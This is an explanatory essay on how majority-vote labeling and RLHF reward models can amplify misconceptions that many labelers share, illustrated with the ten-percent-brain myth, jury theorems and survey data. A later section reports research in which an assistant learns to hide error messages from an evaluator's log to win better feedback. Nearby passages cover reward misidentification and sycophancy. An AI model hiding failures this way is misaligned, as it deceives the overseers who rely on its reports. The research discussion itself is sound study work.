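# How preference and truthfulness data can entrench widely shared human misconceptions

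## How human judgments become training targets

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. They pay people to pick the better of several answers, or to mark statements as true or false, and then adjust the model until its output agrees with those choices. This works well for qualities that most readers can recognize, like clarity or politeness, but less well when most of the people judging believe the same false thing. A misconception here means a false belief that many people hold for the same reason, so that they err in the same way.

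The belief that people use only ten percent of their brains is folklore. Brain mapping suggests that every area has a function and that people use nearly all of the brain nearly all the time. Suppose a user asks an assistant about this, and the model drafts two replies. One confidently confirms the ten percent figure and adds advice on unlocking the rest, while the other explains that the figure is a myth. Five labelers compare the replies, and three of them, who have heard the figure since school, choose the first. The company combines the five judgments by majority vote and keeps a single label, which marks the first reply as better. From this label and others like it, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) learns to give high scores to replies that confidently repeat the ten percent figure. Further training then pushes the assistant towards replies that score well.

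Nobody in this chain lied or was careless. The three labelers made a shared error, meaning they all made the same mistake. Random errors differ from labeler to labeler, so they tend to cancel out as more votes are collected, but extra votes don't remove a shared error.

### From a vote to a reward

The standard method dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022 to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents them as the canonical version.

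The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A model that has only been pretrained on internet text continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with loosely related sentences. Labelers therefore write good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text, word by word. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. A labeler who believes the ten percent figure can write it directly into the training data.

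In the next step, preference comparison, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Companies collect this preference data because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The reward model also starts out as a language model, but engineers replace its last layer so that it returns one number instead of text. Training then fits the gap between two answers' scores to the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. The training data include the prompt, the answers and the labeler's choice, but no separate information about which answer was true.

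The third step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but no human takes part in this last step. OpenAI used 31,000 unlabeled prompts for it, with the reward model replacing the labelers on questions they never saw. A preference the reward model learned from one question about the brain could therefore affect how the assistant answers a request for study tips.

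Ouyang and colleagues put a brake on this step. For an answer y to a prompt x, the assistant earns

score(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant now gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave the answer after step one, and β, which they set at 0.02, fixes the price of moving away. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. It offers much less protection against a popular falsehood. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer the ten-percent reply and the reward model captures this exactly. The score gap is then log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. At the mathematical optimum of the formula, the odds of the false reply against the true one grow by a factor of e^(0.41/0.02), which is hundreds of millions. Real training stops short of the optimum and real reward models are rougher than this, but a 60–40 split among labelers can still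 become a model that gives the majority's answer nearly every time.

Labeling in practice is also often less tidy than the majority vote in the opening example. To limit costs, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, so there was often no vote to count. The reward model combined the labelers' judgments by fitting one set of scores to all their choices. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well those scores predicted other people's choices. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had trained on. So most of what a reward model learns is common to labelers, but that can include shared mistakes as well as shared tastes, and the test does not distinguish between them.

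In a second method, labelers mark individual statements as true or false instead of giving preferences, and a truthfulness classifier learns to predict these labels for new statements. Developers can use the classifier to grade another model's answers, filter data, or provide a reward. The labels reflect labelers' beliefs without mixing in their preferences about tone or style, and labelers usually don't see a correct answer alongside the statement that might change their minds.

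### Who labels, and under what instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about nine in ten had a university degree. To get the job, candidates had to spot sensitive content, write careful replies to sensitive prompts, and rank answers much as the researchers did. The ranking test would screen out some candidates with poor factual knowledge, but OpenAI did not test that knowledge directly. Once hired, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

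The labeling guidance that Ouyang and colleagues published is one of the few such documents publicly available. It defines a truthful output as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say the matter is not totally clear. But this guidance was for the final evaluations, in which labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When OpenAI collected the training labels, it told labelers to put helpfulness first. Even the published guidance allows labelers to rank a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful one outside high-stakes fields like medicine and law. A labeler who had some doubt about the ten percent figure could have chosen the encouraging reply and stayed within the rules.

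Misconceptions are harder to catch when the labeler has no doubt. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. That rule is sensible for computer code or an unfamiliar language, but it will catch few misconceptions, because people who hold one do not feel that they are missing anything. The printed guidance has no rule for or against looking things up.

Anthropic gave its workers more latitude. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers recruited crowd workers, who are non-experts paid to label data, usually online and by the task. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data in the early phase. Workers chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies, largely by intuition. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts much, and they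 often preferred replies with dead web links, which are among the easiest falsehoods to detect. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That is a reasonable bet when workers make random errors, but a poor one when they share the same misconception.

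Some studies don't let labelers check facts. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on 266 misconceptions, with five judgments collected on each, in which crowd workers had to choose between replies without consulting external sources. This restriction isolates what people already believe, but it also makes the results a poor guide to projects in which labelers can use a search engine.

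### What had changed by 2026

Much of this has since changed. According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, professional workforces label the data for the most popular models, and a contract of around half a million dollars counts as small. Instructions have grown into long working documents. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, an undated guide from a company that supplies labelers, recommends putting task guidelines, a style guide, a grading rubric and examples in one document that the client keeps revising. AI models also make many of the comparisons, sometimes using a list of written principles, though Lambert reports that the leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

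Since late 2024, developers have also increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one particular prompt. An AI grader checks each answer against the list. A rubric changes where a misconception can enter. Lambert reprints a template for science questions that builds the rubric from an ideal reference answer and also asks for common pitfalls. Errors in the grader's own knowledge matter much less if the reference answer on the brain is right, but if it repeats the myth, the grader will reward the myth on every attempt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass. This suits mathematics and code, but someone still has to write the answer key for a question about the brain.

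Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between sources of labels is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. This may hold for matters of taste, but it fails for misconceptions, because human errors then lean in one direction and so bias the labels.

### Misconceptions and other kinds of bad label

Many labels look wrong for reasons other than a shared misconception. A labeler who knows the truth about the brain may read too quickly or click the wrong button, a random error that a second and third opinion will usually fix. Labelers may also disagree about whether an anxious user needs brisk advice or a warm reply, which is a dispute about values that no fact would settle. Other questions, such as how the brain produces consciousness, have no settled answer yet. An overconfident answer to one of those deserves a low rating, but a labeler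 who prefers one theory to another has not accepted a known falsehood.

Preference labels are ambiguous too. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense; the labeler only preferred it to the alternative. Someone who votes for the ten-percent reply might believe it, or might only like its cheerful tone. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures preference and correctness separately. It scored reward models on 16,038 preference votes from 6,120 people, and then on pairs in which one answer was verifiably correct and the other was not. In the second test, the best dedicated reward model chose the correct answer 69% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The questions came from benchmarks in subjects like mathematics, science and programming, so the errors need not involve popular myths, but they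 show that a reward model can score well on preference and still often choose the wrong answer.

People most often confuse this problem with sycophancy, which Lambert defines as agreeing too readily with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the expense of truth. OpenAI warned that WebGPT, its early model that searched the web and cited sources, tended to reinforce what users already believed. In the brain example, however, the user asked a neutral question without stating a belief, and the labelers rewarded a falsehood that they believed themselves. The two problems can occur together, as when a user writes "since we only use ten percent of our brains" and the labeler agrees, but they need different remedies. Telling labelers to reward polite disagreement with mistaken users helps only if the labelers can recognize the mistake.

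### Three claims that need separate evidence

The story of the ten percent myth runs together three claims, and each could be true while the next is false.

The first is that people share the error. A survey or a set of crowd votes can show this if the wrong answers cluster on one falsehood instead of scattering.

The second claim is that labels and reward models encode the myth. This does not follow automatically. A labeler who believes the myth but reads a clear correction next to it may well choose the correction. A reward model may also learn from thousands of other comparisons to favor careful, well-explained answers, and do the same on the brain question. Checking the claim requires inspecting the labels and then having the reward model score true and false answers of similar style. Outsiders have seldom been able to do this. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks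 of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that companies had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, even while the finished assistants were heavily scrutinized.

InstructGPT is a suspected example of labeling instructions influencing a reward model through the labels. The model hedged too much, and sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had asked labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The labelers may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to favor it. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it concerns a habit of style, which probably spreads more easily than a particular false fact.

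The third claim is that the trained model repeats the falsehood because of the labels. A false answer alone cannot show this, because the model may have learned the myth from internet text before any labeler was involved. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such errors to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, which could cause them even if no labeler held a false belief. A proper test would compare the model's answers to the same neutral question before and after preference training, and ideally also compare them with the answers of a second copy trained on corrected labels. Broad measurements so far suggest that preference training does not make models less truthful overall. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular falsehoods,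 human graders found most versions of InstructGPT somewhat more truthful than the GPT-3 models they came from. Anthropic's larger models also improved on that benchmark after training on the judgments of workers who seldom checked facts. However, a model's average score can rise even if it gets worse on the particular questions that most labelers get wrong.

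## Why more labels do not remove a shared error

The usual defense against bad labels is to ask several people about each item and keep the answer most of them give, called the consensus label. The argument for this goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that choose between a right verdict and a wrong one. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 68% with five, and about 85% with 25.

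The theorem also implies that when independent labelers are each right less than half the time, every added pair makes the majority less accurate. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority is right 35% of the time with three labelers, 32% with five and 15% with 25, so the best panel has one member. Labelers who had no idea would guess and be right half the time. Labelers who do worse than that must have some reason to pick the wrong answer, such as a misconception.

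*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule is the best way to combine the votes of independent, equally able voters who are each right more than half the time. On questions where such voters are each right less than half the time, the best rule is to take the minority's answer, but no one knows in advance which questions those are.

### A thousand questions

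Suppose a labeling project has 1,000 true-or-false items. On 900 ordinary items, each labeler is right with probability 0.8. On the other 100, which involve misconceptions, each labeler is right with probability 0.3. Psychologists call a question that most people get wrong a consensually wrong item. These probabilities are invented to illustrate where errors occur, and the accuracy of real crowds varies from question to question.

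| Labelers per item | Wrong labels on 900 ordinary items | Wrong labels on 100 misconceptions | Total wrong | Share on misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 70 | 250 | 28% |
| 5 | 52 | 84 | 136 | 62% |
| 25 | fewer than 1 | 98 | 99 | over 99% |

Going from one labeler to 25 removes three fifths of the errors, so overall accuracy improves, but the number of wrong labels on misconceptions rises from 70 to 98. With still more labelers, the total number of errors rises slightly to 100, because a very large panel no longer labels the occasional misconception correctly by chance.

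The remaining errors are also hard to spot. A dataset that stores one consensus label per item does not show that the vote was split. If the company has a second panel of 25 people from the same population relabel everything as a check, the new panel will repeat the wrong label on about 98 of the 100 misconceptions, and the company could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

Discarding every item on which labelers disagree helps only partly. With five labelers, about 312 of the 1,000 items get a unanimous vote, and about 17 of those votes are wrong. The filter cuts the error rate from 13.6% to 5.5%, but it discards more than two thirds of the data, and nearly all the remaining wrong labels are on misconceptions.

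### When votes depend on one another

So far we have assumed that labelers judge each question independently, an assumption that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated." It can fail even if the labelers never meet, because votes become correlated whenever something influences several voters at once, such as shared evidence, a shared language or method, or even a hot and noisy room (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, two labelers on different continents may have read the same magazine article about the brain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that labeling conditions can bias many labelers in the same direction, and that checking whether they agree will not remove this bias.

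Votes can be treated as independent if we look only at cases where the common influence is fixed. For example, the votes of people who have all heard the ten percent myth may be independent of one another. But these people are right on that question less than half the time, so the theorem's other assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proved a weaker theorem. It assumes that circumstances favor the truth to any given degree at least as often as they mislead to that degree. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the share of cases in which circumstances favor the truth, plus half the share in which they favor neither side. The thousand-question example does not exactly meet this assumption, but its limit can be worked out in the same way and is 90%.

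Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent labelers a correlated panel is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics. For k labelers whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ,

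effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

Labelers' errors are correlated in this way in the thousand-question example. A labeler gets 25% of all items wrong. But an item that one labeler got wrong is more likely than average to involve a misconception, so the chance that a second labeler also gets it wrong rises to 34%. This gives a correlation of 0.12. Five labelers are then equivalent to 3.4 independent ones and 25 are equivalent to 6.4, and adding more never raises the figure above 8.3.

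Even an effective number of nine overstates the panel's accuracy. Nine independent labelers who were each right 75% of the time would reach the right majority on 95% of items, while the real panel levels off at 90%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for converting an effective number into a majority's accuracy, which also yields 95% here. The effective number measures how much the vote count varies, but does not show whether the errors are spread across many items or concentrated on a few. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), on AI models that predict share prices, points out that pairwise correlations alone do not determine how often even three voters reach the right majority.

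That paper also gives a formula for one simple kind of correlation between labelers. If each labeler is right with probability p, the accuracy of a three-person majority changes from 3p² − 2p³ with no correlation to p with complete correlation. For p = 0.6, accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, and for p = 0.4 it rises from 35% to 40%. So when most people share a misconception, the majority is wrong slightly less often if labelers are correlated than if they are independent, because labelers who always agree are equivalent to one labeler.

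Kohli estimated effective numbers for both people and AI models, using tests in which 100 people had judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. These figures probably understate the problem for misconceptions, because Kohli counted a label as an error when it differed from the majority of the 100 people, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Nine AI models were equivalent to only a little over two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

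Correlation between judges also distorts reported statistics. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges of preference pairs provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In one comparison, counting each of 1,000 votes separately gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair once lowered the statistic to 1.52, below the threshold.

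### From a 70% majority to a 98% answer

A reward model turns votes into scores, usually by the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model puts the probability that a labeler prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, the probabilities implied by the fitted scores approximate those in the population of labelers. If 70% of labelers prefer the false answer, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of that answer. Hiring more labelers makes the estimate more precise, but it stays near 0.85.

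Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards high scores, held back by the same kind of penalty that InstructGPT used, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty with price β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact optimum. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). For the odds of the false answer against the true one, this means

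final odds = starting odds × e^(gap/β) = starting odds × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. An assistant that gave the false answer 1% of the time before training (odds of 1 to 99) gives it 98% of the time afterward (odds of about 48 to 1). The result depends heavily on the labelers' split and the penalty. The table below gives the final share for an answer that starts at 1%.

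| Labelers who prefer the false answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 41% | 98% |
| 80% | 3.9% | 91% | over 99.9% |

With no penalty, the assistant would give only the majority's answer, even if the majority were narrow. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty that would make the assistant's answers divide in the same proportions as the labelers' preferences. The paper proposes this only for questions with no single correct answer. It would work poorly on a question of fact, because an assistant that matched these labelers would still give the false answer 70% of the time.

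Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A behavior becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(r/β) across the starting model's answers. They studied agreement with mistaken users, but the theorem holds for any measurable behavior, including repeating a myth in answer to a neutral question.

They observe that a behavior can score worse on average and still spread. Most versions of the ten-percent reply might lose to the correction, but if a few charming ones score extremely well, strong optimization will favor those few. They also observe that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is already confident in the correct answer, but by the formula above it has to be very confident. With a 70% majority and β at 0.1, a false answer that starts at one in a million ends at about 0.5%, and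 one that starts at 1% ends at about 98%.

Some developers skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-N, where they sample N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N also amplifies whatever is common among the top-scoring answers. If the false answer always outscores the true one and the model gives it 1% of the time, then best-of-16 returns it 15% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time. The size of the score gap doesn't matter because the method uses only the ranking. A 51% majority for the false answer therefore has the same effect as a 90% one, if the reward model has learned the majority's preference correctly.

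All these figures come from an idealized calculation that fits each question separately, so nothing the reward model learns from other questions affects the score. The figures for reinforcement learning also assume that optimization runs to completion. In practice, training stops early and can only reinforce answers that the assistant produces. Learning from other comparisons may also shrink or widen the reward model's gap on the brain question. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models carry bad labels over to new questions.

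Reward models can generalize incorrectly even from correct labels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots on artificial preferences derived from a known correct reward. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, the reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, yet the robot trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the correct reward. The robot trained on the reward model had learned to fold its arm and spin. Held-out accuracy is an even weaker check for a shared misconception, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake.

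The calculation also assumes that the reward model is trained on all the individual votes. If a company merges them first and keeps only the consensus label, the data shows the false answer winning every time and omits the minority's 30%. If the model were fitted to that question alone, the score gap would then grow without limit. Only early stopping, or what the model learns from other questions, would limit the gap.

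### Random and systematic noise

Learning theory treats random label errors very differently from non-random ones. In the simplest case, every label flips with the same probability η < 1/2, whatever the question. True statements still get the label "true" more often than false ones do, so with enough labels the correct answer still gets the most votes. The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², or about three times as many when 20% of them flip and 25 times as many when 40% do. A model doesn't need several labels for the same question, because random flips don't depend on what a question says and so tend to cancel over many similar questions.

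Systematic errors depend on the question, and more labels may not reduce them. Suppose 70% of labelers say that people use only ten percent of their brains. The votes on this question would look the same whether the claim was true or a myth, so no method that uses only the votes can tell which it is, even with a million more of them. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence about the brain or knowledge of which questions mislead people. A model can also learn a systematic error. If myths tend to have familiar, catchy wording, a model trained on the labels can get better at predicting where people will go wrong, and its test scores will improve as it does.

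*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tested this with two sets of questions designed around cognitive biases. Each question came with three biased responses and one unbiased one. Reward models trained in the usual way learned to predict the biased majority, and chose the correct answer about 2% of the time on one set and 9–10% on the other. With the same data, a method that adjusted for each question how reliable the human choices were assumed to be reached 68% and 49%. Treating a wrong label as less reliable does not by itself reveal the right answer, so the improvement probably came from the unbiased responses or from what the model had already learned.

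### Evaluators who believe something false

If the votes alone are not enough, knowing what the voters believe might help. Lang and co-authors work out the mathematics of this in two papers. They cite a 2017 case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts from video. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but the judges rewarded it because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

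Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did and fills in the rest from belief. For each observation the evaluator might make, a table B lists how likely they think each possible course of events is. If G lists how good each course of events really is to the evaluator, then B·G gives how good each observation looks to them. The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to B·G rather than G. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats how good the behavior looks as how good it is. Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favors the system whose behavior looks best to the evaluator. Their proof covers settings in which the same events always produce the same observation.

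In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. If the evaluator thinks that a log without errors rarely conceals a failed installation, hiding the errors gets the best feedback, and the assistant learns to do it. A thousand evaluators who shared this belief would give the same feedback as one.

Hiding errors is an example of what they call deceptive inflation, in which a system looks better partly because people overestimate it more. They also define overjustification, in which a system gives up real value so that people won't underestimate it, for example by printing a long log that nobody wants to read. If none of the behaviors that look best is truly best, the trained system must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best system.

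Lang and colleagues then asked what a developer who knew B exactly could recover. The evaluator's choices reveal B·G, up to a constant that makes no difference. But two different sets of values can give the same B·G, and then no amount of feedback can distinguish them. They call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. It consists of the changes to G that are possible in the given environment but leave B·G unchanged. When the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the right values.

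The evaluator's feedback leaves their values ambiguous in some of the paper's examples but not in others. In the hidden-errors example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and some values consistent with the feedback would still make hiding errors the best policy. In the logging example, there is no such ambiguity. In small simulations of four settings, standard RLHF learned the wrong behavior in all of them. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best behavior in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. The paper also proves that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

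Unlike these evaluators, a labeler who believes a myth can read the whole answer. Lang and Forré (2025) also cover this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe behavior by its features, such as whether an answer is correct, and allow the evaluator to be wrong about a feature even when nothing is hidden. The true value of an answer is the sum of its actual features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, calculated from the features the evaluator believes the answer has.

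Suppose a labeler gives 3 points for truth and 1 for cheerfulness, and the developer knows what the labeler believes but not these weights. The labeler gives 4 points to a cheerful reply repeating the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, believing it is true, and 0 to a dry correction, believing it is false. A reward model trained in the standard way would learn to score the myth at 4 and the correction at 0. The developer knows the labeler thought the first reply was both true and cheerful, but still can't work out the weights, because a labeler who gave 4 points for cheerfulness and none for truth would have produced the same ratings. Now suppose the labeler gives 1 point to a cheerful reply on another subject, correctly recognizing that it is false. The developer can then infer that cheerfulness is worth 1 point and truth 3. Applying these weights to whether each reply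 is actually true and cheerful gives the myth 1 point and the correction 3, so the correction now ranks higher.

Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity of this kind. They proved that a model is complete if adding, subtracting and scaling the combinations of features the evaluator believes they see can produce every combination that actually occurs. In the example, the third reply met this condition. A false belief is therefore not an obstacle if the developer knows about it and the ratings cover enough different cases.

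However, the calculation relied on knowing that the ten percent figure is a myth, and a developer who knows that could correct the label. The method recovers how much the labeler cares about truth, which is useful on other questions only if the developer or the AI system knows the facts better than the labeler does.

No one can write down all the features that a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the developer's model match the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The model need only be flexible enough to represent every set of values and ratings that the true beliefs allow. If it is also complete, it recovers the right values. But a more flexible model is harder to make complete, because it leaves more for the feedback to determine. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain features close to those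 people use. This proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it. For it to work on misconceptions about the brain, the AI model would have to represent what people believe separately from what is true.

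## How often crowds are wrong together

The damage a misconception does to consensus labels depends mainly on how many labelers hold it. National surveys of science knowledge offer the largest samples for estimating this. In autumn 2024, pollsters for Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) asked people in 35 countries whether each of ten statements was true or false. The table gives average results for six of the statements in the European Union, where Eurobarometer interviewed 26,510 people.

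| Statement | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's population is more than 10 billion (false) | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (false) | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Lasers work by focusing sound waves (false) | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| Natural cycles cause most climate change (false) | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Humans developed from earlier species of animals (true) | 67% | 27% | 6% |
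| The earliest humans lived alongside dinosaurs (false) | 68% | 23% | 9% |

Only the population statement got more wrong answers than right ones. Of the people who answered, 52% were wrong, so it narrowly counts as consensually wrong.

Accuracy varied widely between countries. On antibiotics, 81% of Swedes but 23% of Greeks answered correctly, and in 14 of the 27 member states the wrong answer was more common than the right one. If a company asked five randomly chosen Swedes to label the antibiotics statement, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, compared with roughly 10% for five Greeks. The same statement and instructions could therefore produce opposite consensus labels depending on where the company recruits.

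### Guesses, wording and real beliefs

A wrong answer to a true-or-false question may be a guess rather than a false belief. Suppose that 9% of people know how lasers work, 19% admit that they don't, and the other 72% guess. Half of the guessers will be right by luck, which gives 45% right and 36% wrong, exactly the result in the table. So it is possible that almost nobody believes lasers focus sound. If so, extra votes would fix the label. But random guessing cannot explain the Greek result on antibiotics, because guessers would be right about as often as wrong.

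Some survey figures overstate how common a misconception is because they count "don't know" as an error. In the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020), 50% of 1,175 American respondents correctly answered a 2018 question about whether antibiotics kill viruses. The Board's *U.S. Public Perceptions of COVID-19 Research* (2022) describes the other half as believing that they do, but that half includes everyone who said "don't know" or refused to answer. *A mixed methods study to understand patient expectations for antibiotics* reports wrong answers separately. Of its 1,509 respondents, 43.6% were right and 33.0% were wrong. Counting everyone who wasn't right as holding the misconception would have raised its rate from 33% to 56%.

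The wording of a question also affects how many people answer it correctly. In 2008 the American pollsters tested one fact in two opposite forms that differed by one word. When they asked 1,506 people whether the father's gene decides a baby's sex, 62% correctly said yes. When they asked 515 others whether the mother's gene decides it, 72% correctly said no. The habit of agreeing with statements doesn't explain this ten-point difference, because it would have produced more correct answers to the first question than to the second.

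Other questions measure acceptance as well as knowledge. Only 49% of Americans agreed in 2018 that humans developed from earlier species. According to Popular Science's *Everything Americans know about science in seven graphs*, more people answered correctly when the question began "according to the theory of evolution" or when it asked about elephants instead of humans. Some who answered wrongly evidently knew what biologists say but didn't accept it. A labeler like that might mark a true statement false, so the plain wording may be a better guide to how labelers would judge such statements.

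The method of interviewing can also change the results. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of correct answers on antibiotics fell by 31 points in Portugal, 29 in Czechia and 28 in Belgium. These drops are implausibly large for three years, and in all three countries the pollsters had completely changed how they conducted interviews. Some of the 2021 respondents had answered online, where they could have looked up the answers. Eurobarometer advises caution about such comparisons.

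Even the answer key can be debatable. Eurobarometer counts "the oxygen we breathe comes from plants" as true, and 14% of people got it wrong. But microscopic ocean life produces roughly half of the world's oxygen, and biologists don't class much of it as plants. A few of those people may have answered "false" because they knew this.

### Where shared errors come from

These surveys didn't cover why people believed something, but some misconceptions have a likely source. People probably assume that antibiotics work against viruses because antibiotics cure many infections and viruses cause infections. The mistake is especially easy to make for someone who once took antibiotics for a cold and then got better.

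Other errors come from intuition. The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that American physics educators published in 1992, covers everyday motion and uses common student beliefs as its wrong options. One such belief is that when a truck hits a small car, the truck pushes harder on the car than the car pushes back. The two forces are equal, but the car is damaged much more, so the wrong answer feels right. Guessing is also easier to detect than in a true-or-false quiz, because guessers spread their answers over five options, while students who share an intuition tend to choose the same one.

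Some people learned their misconceptions at school. For decades, textbooks printed a map of the tongue with sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back, although every part of the tongue that has taste buds can detect all the basic tastes. A labeler who remembers the map from a textbook has seemingly good evidence for it.

The ten percent myth probably owes more to repetition. People tend to judge a false statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people rate the truth of some statements, and later rate a list that mixes those statements with new ones. On average they give the repeated statements higher ratings, even though they have learned nothing more about them. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *Scaling up fact-checking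 using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites the effect as a reason for social media companies to show false stories to fewer people in the first place.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Labeling projects combine people's judgments rather than counting individual beliefs as surveys do. Allen and colleagues tested how well this works for news, using 207 of the articles that Facebook's software had flagged as candidates for fact-checking. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each person rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, taking up to half an hour on each.

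The three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only half the articles, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When the lay raters also saw who had published each article, the average rating of 22 people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. On this measure, a small crowd did at least as well as a single fact-checker.

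However, adding people stopped helping at about 26. Even on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, a crowd of that size correctly classified only 83% as true or not true. Some of the remaining errors must come from how little a headline reveals, but people shared these errors, since more votes would not have removed them.

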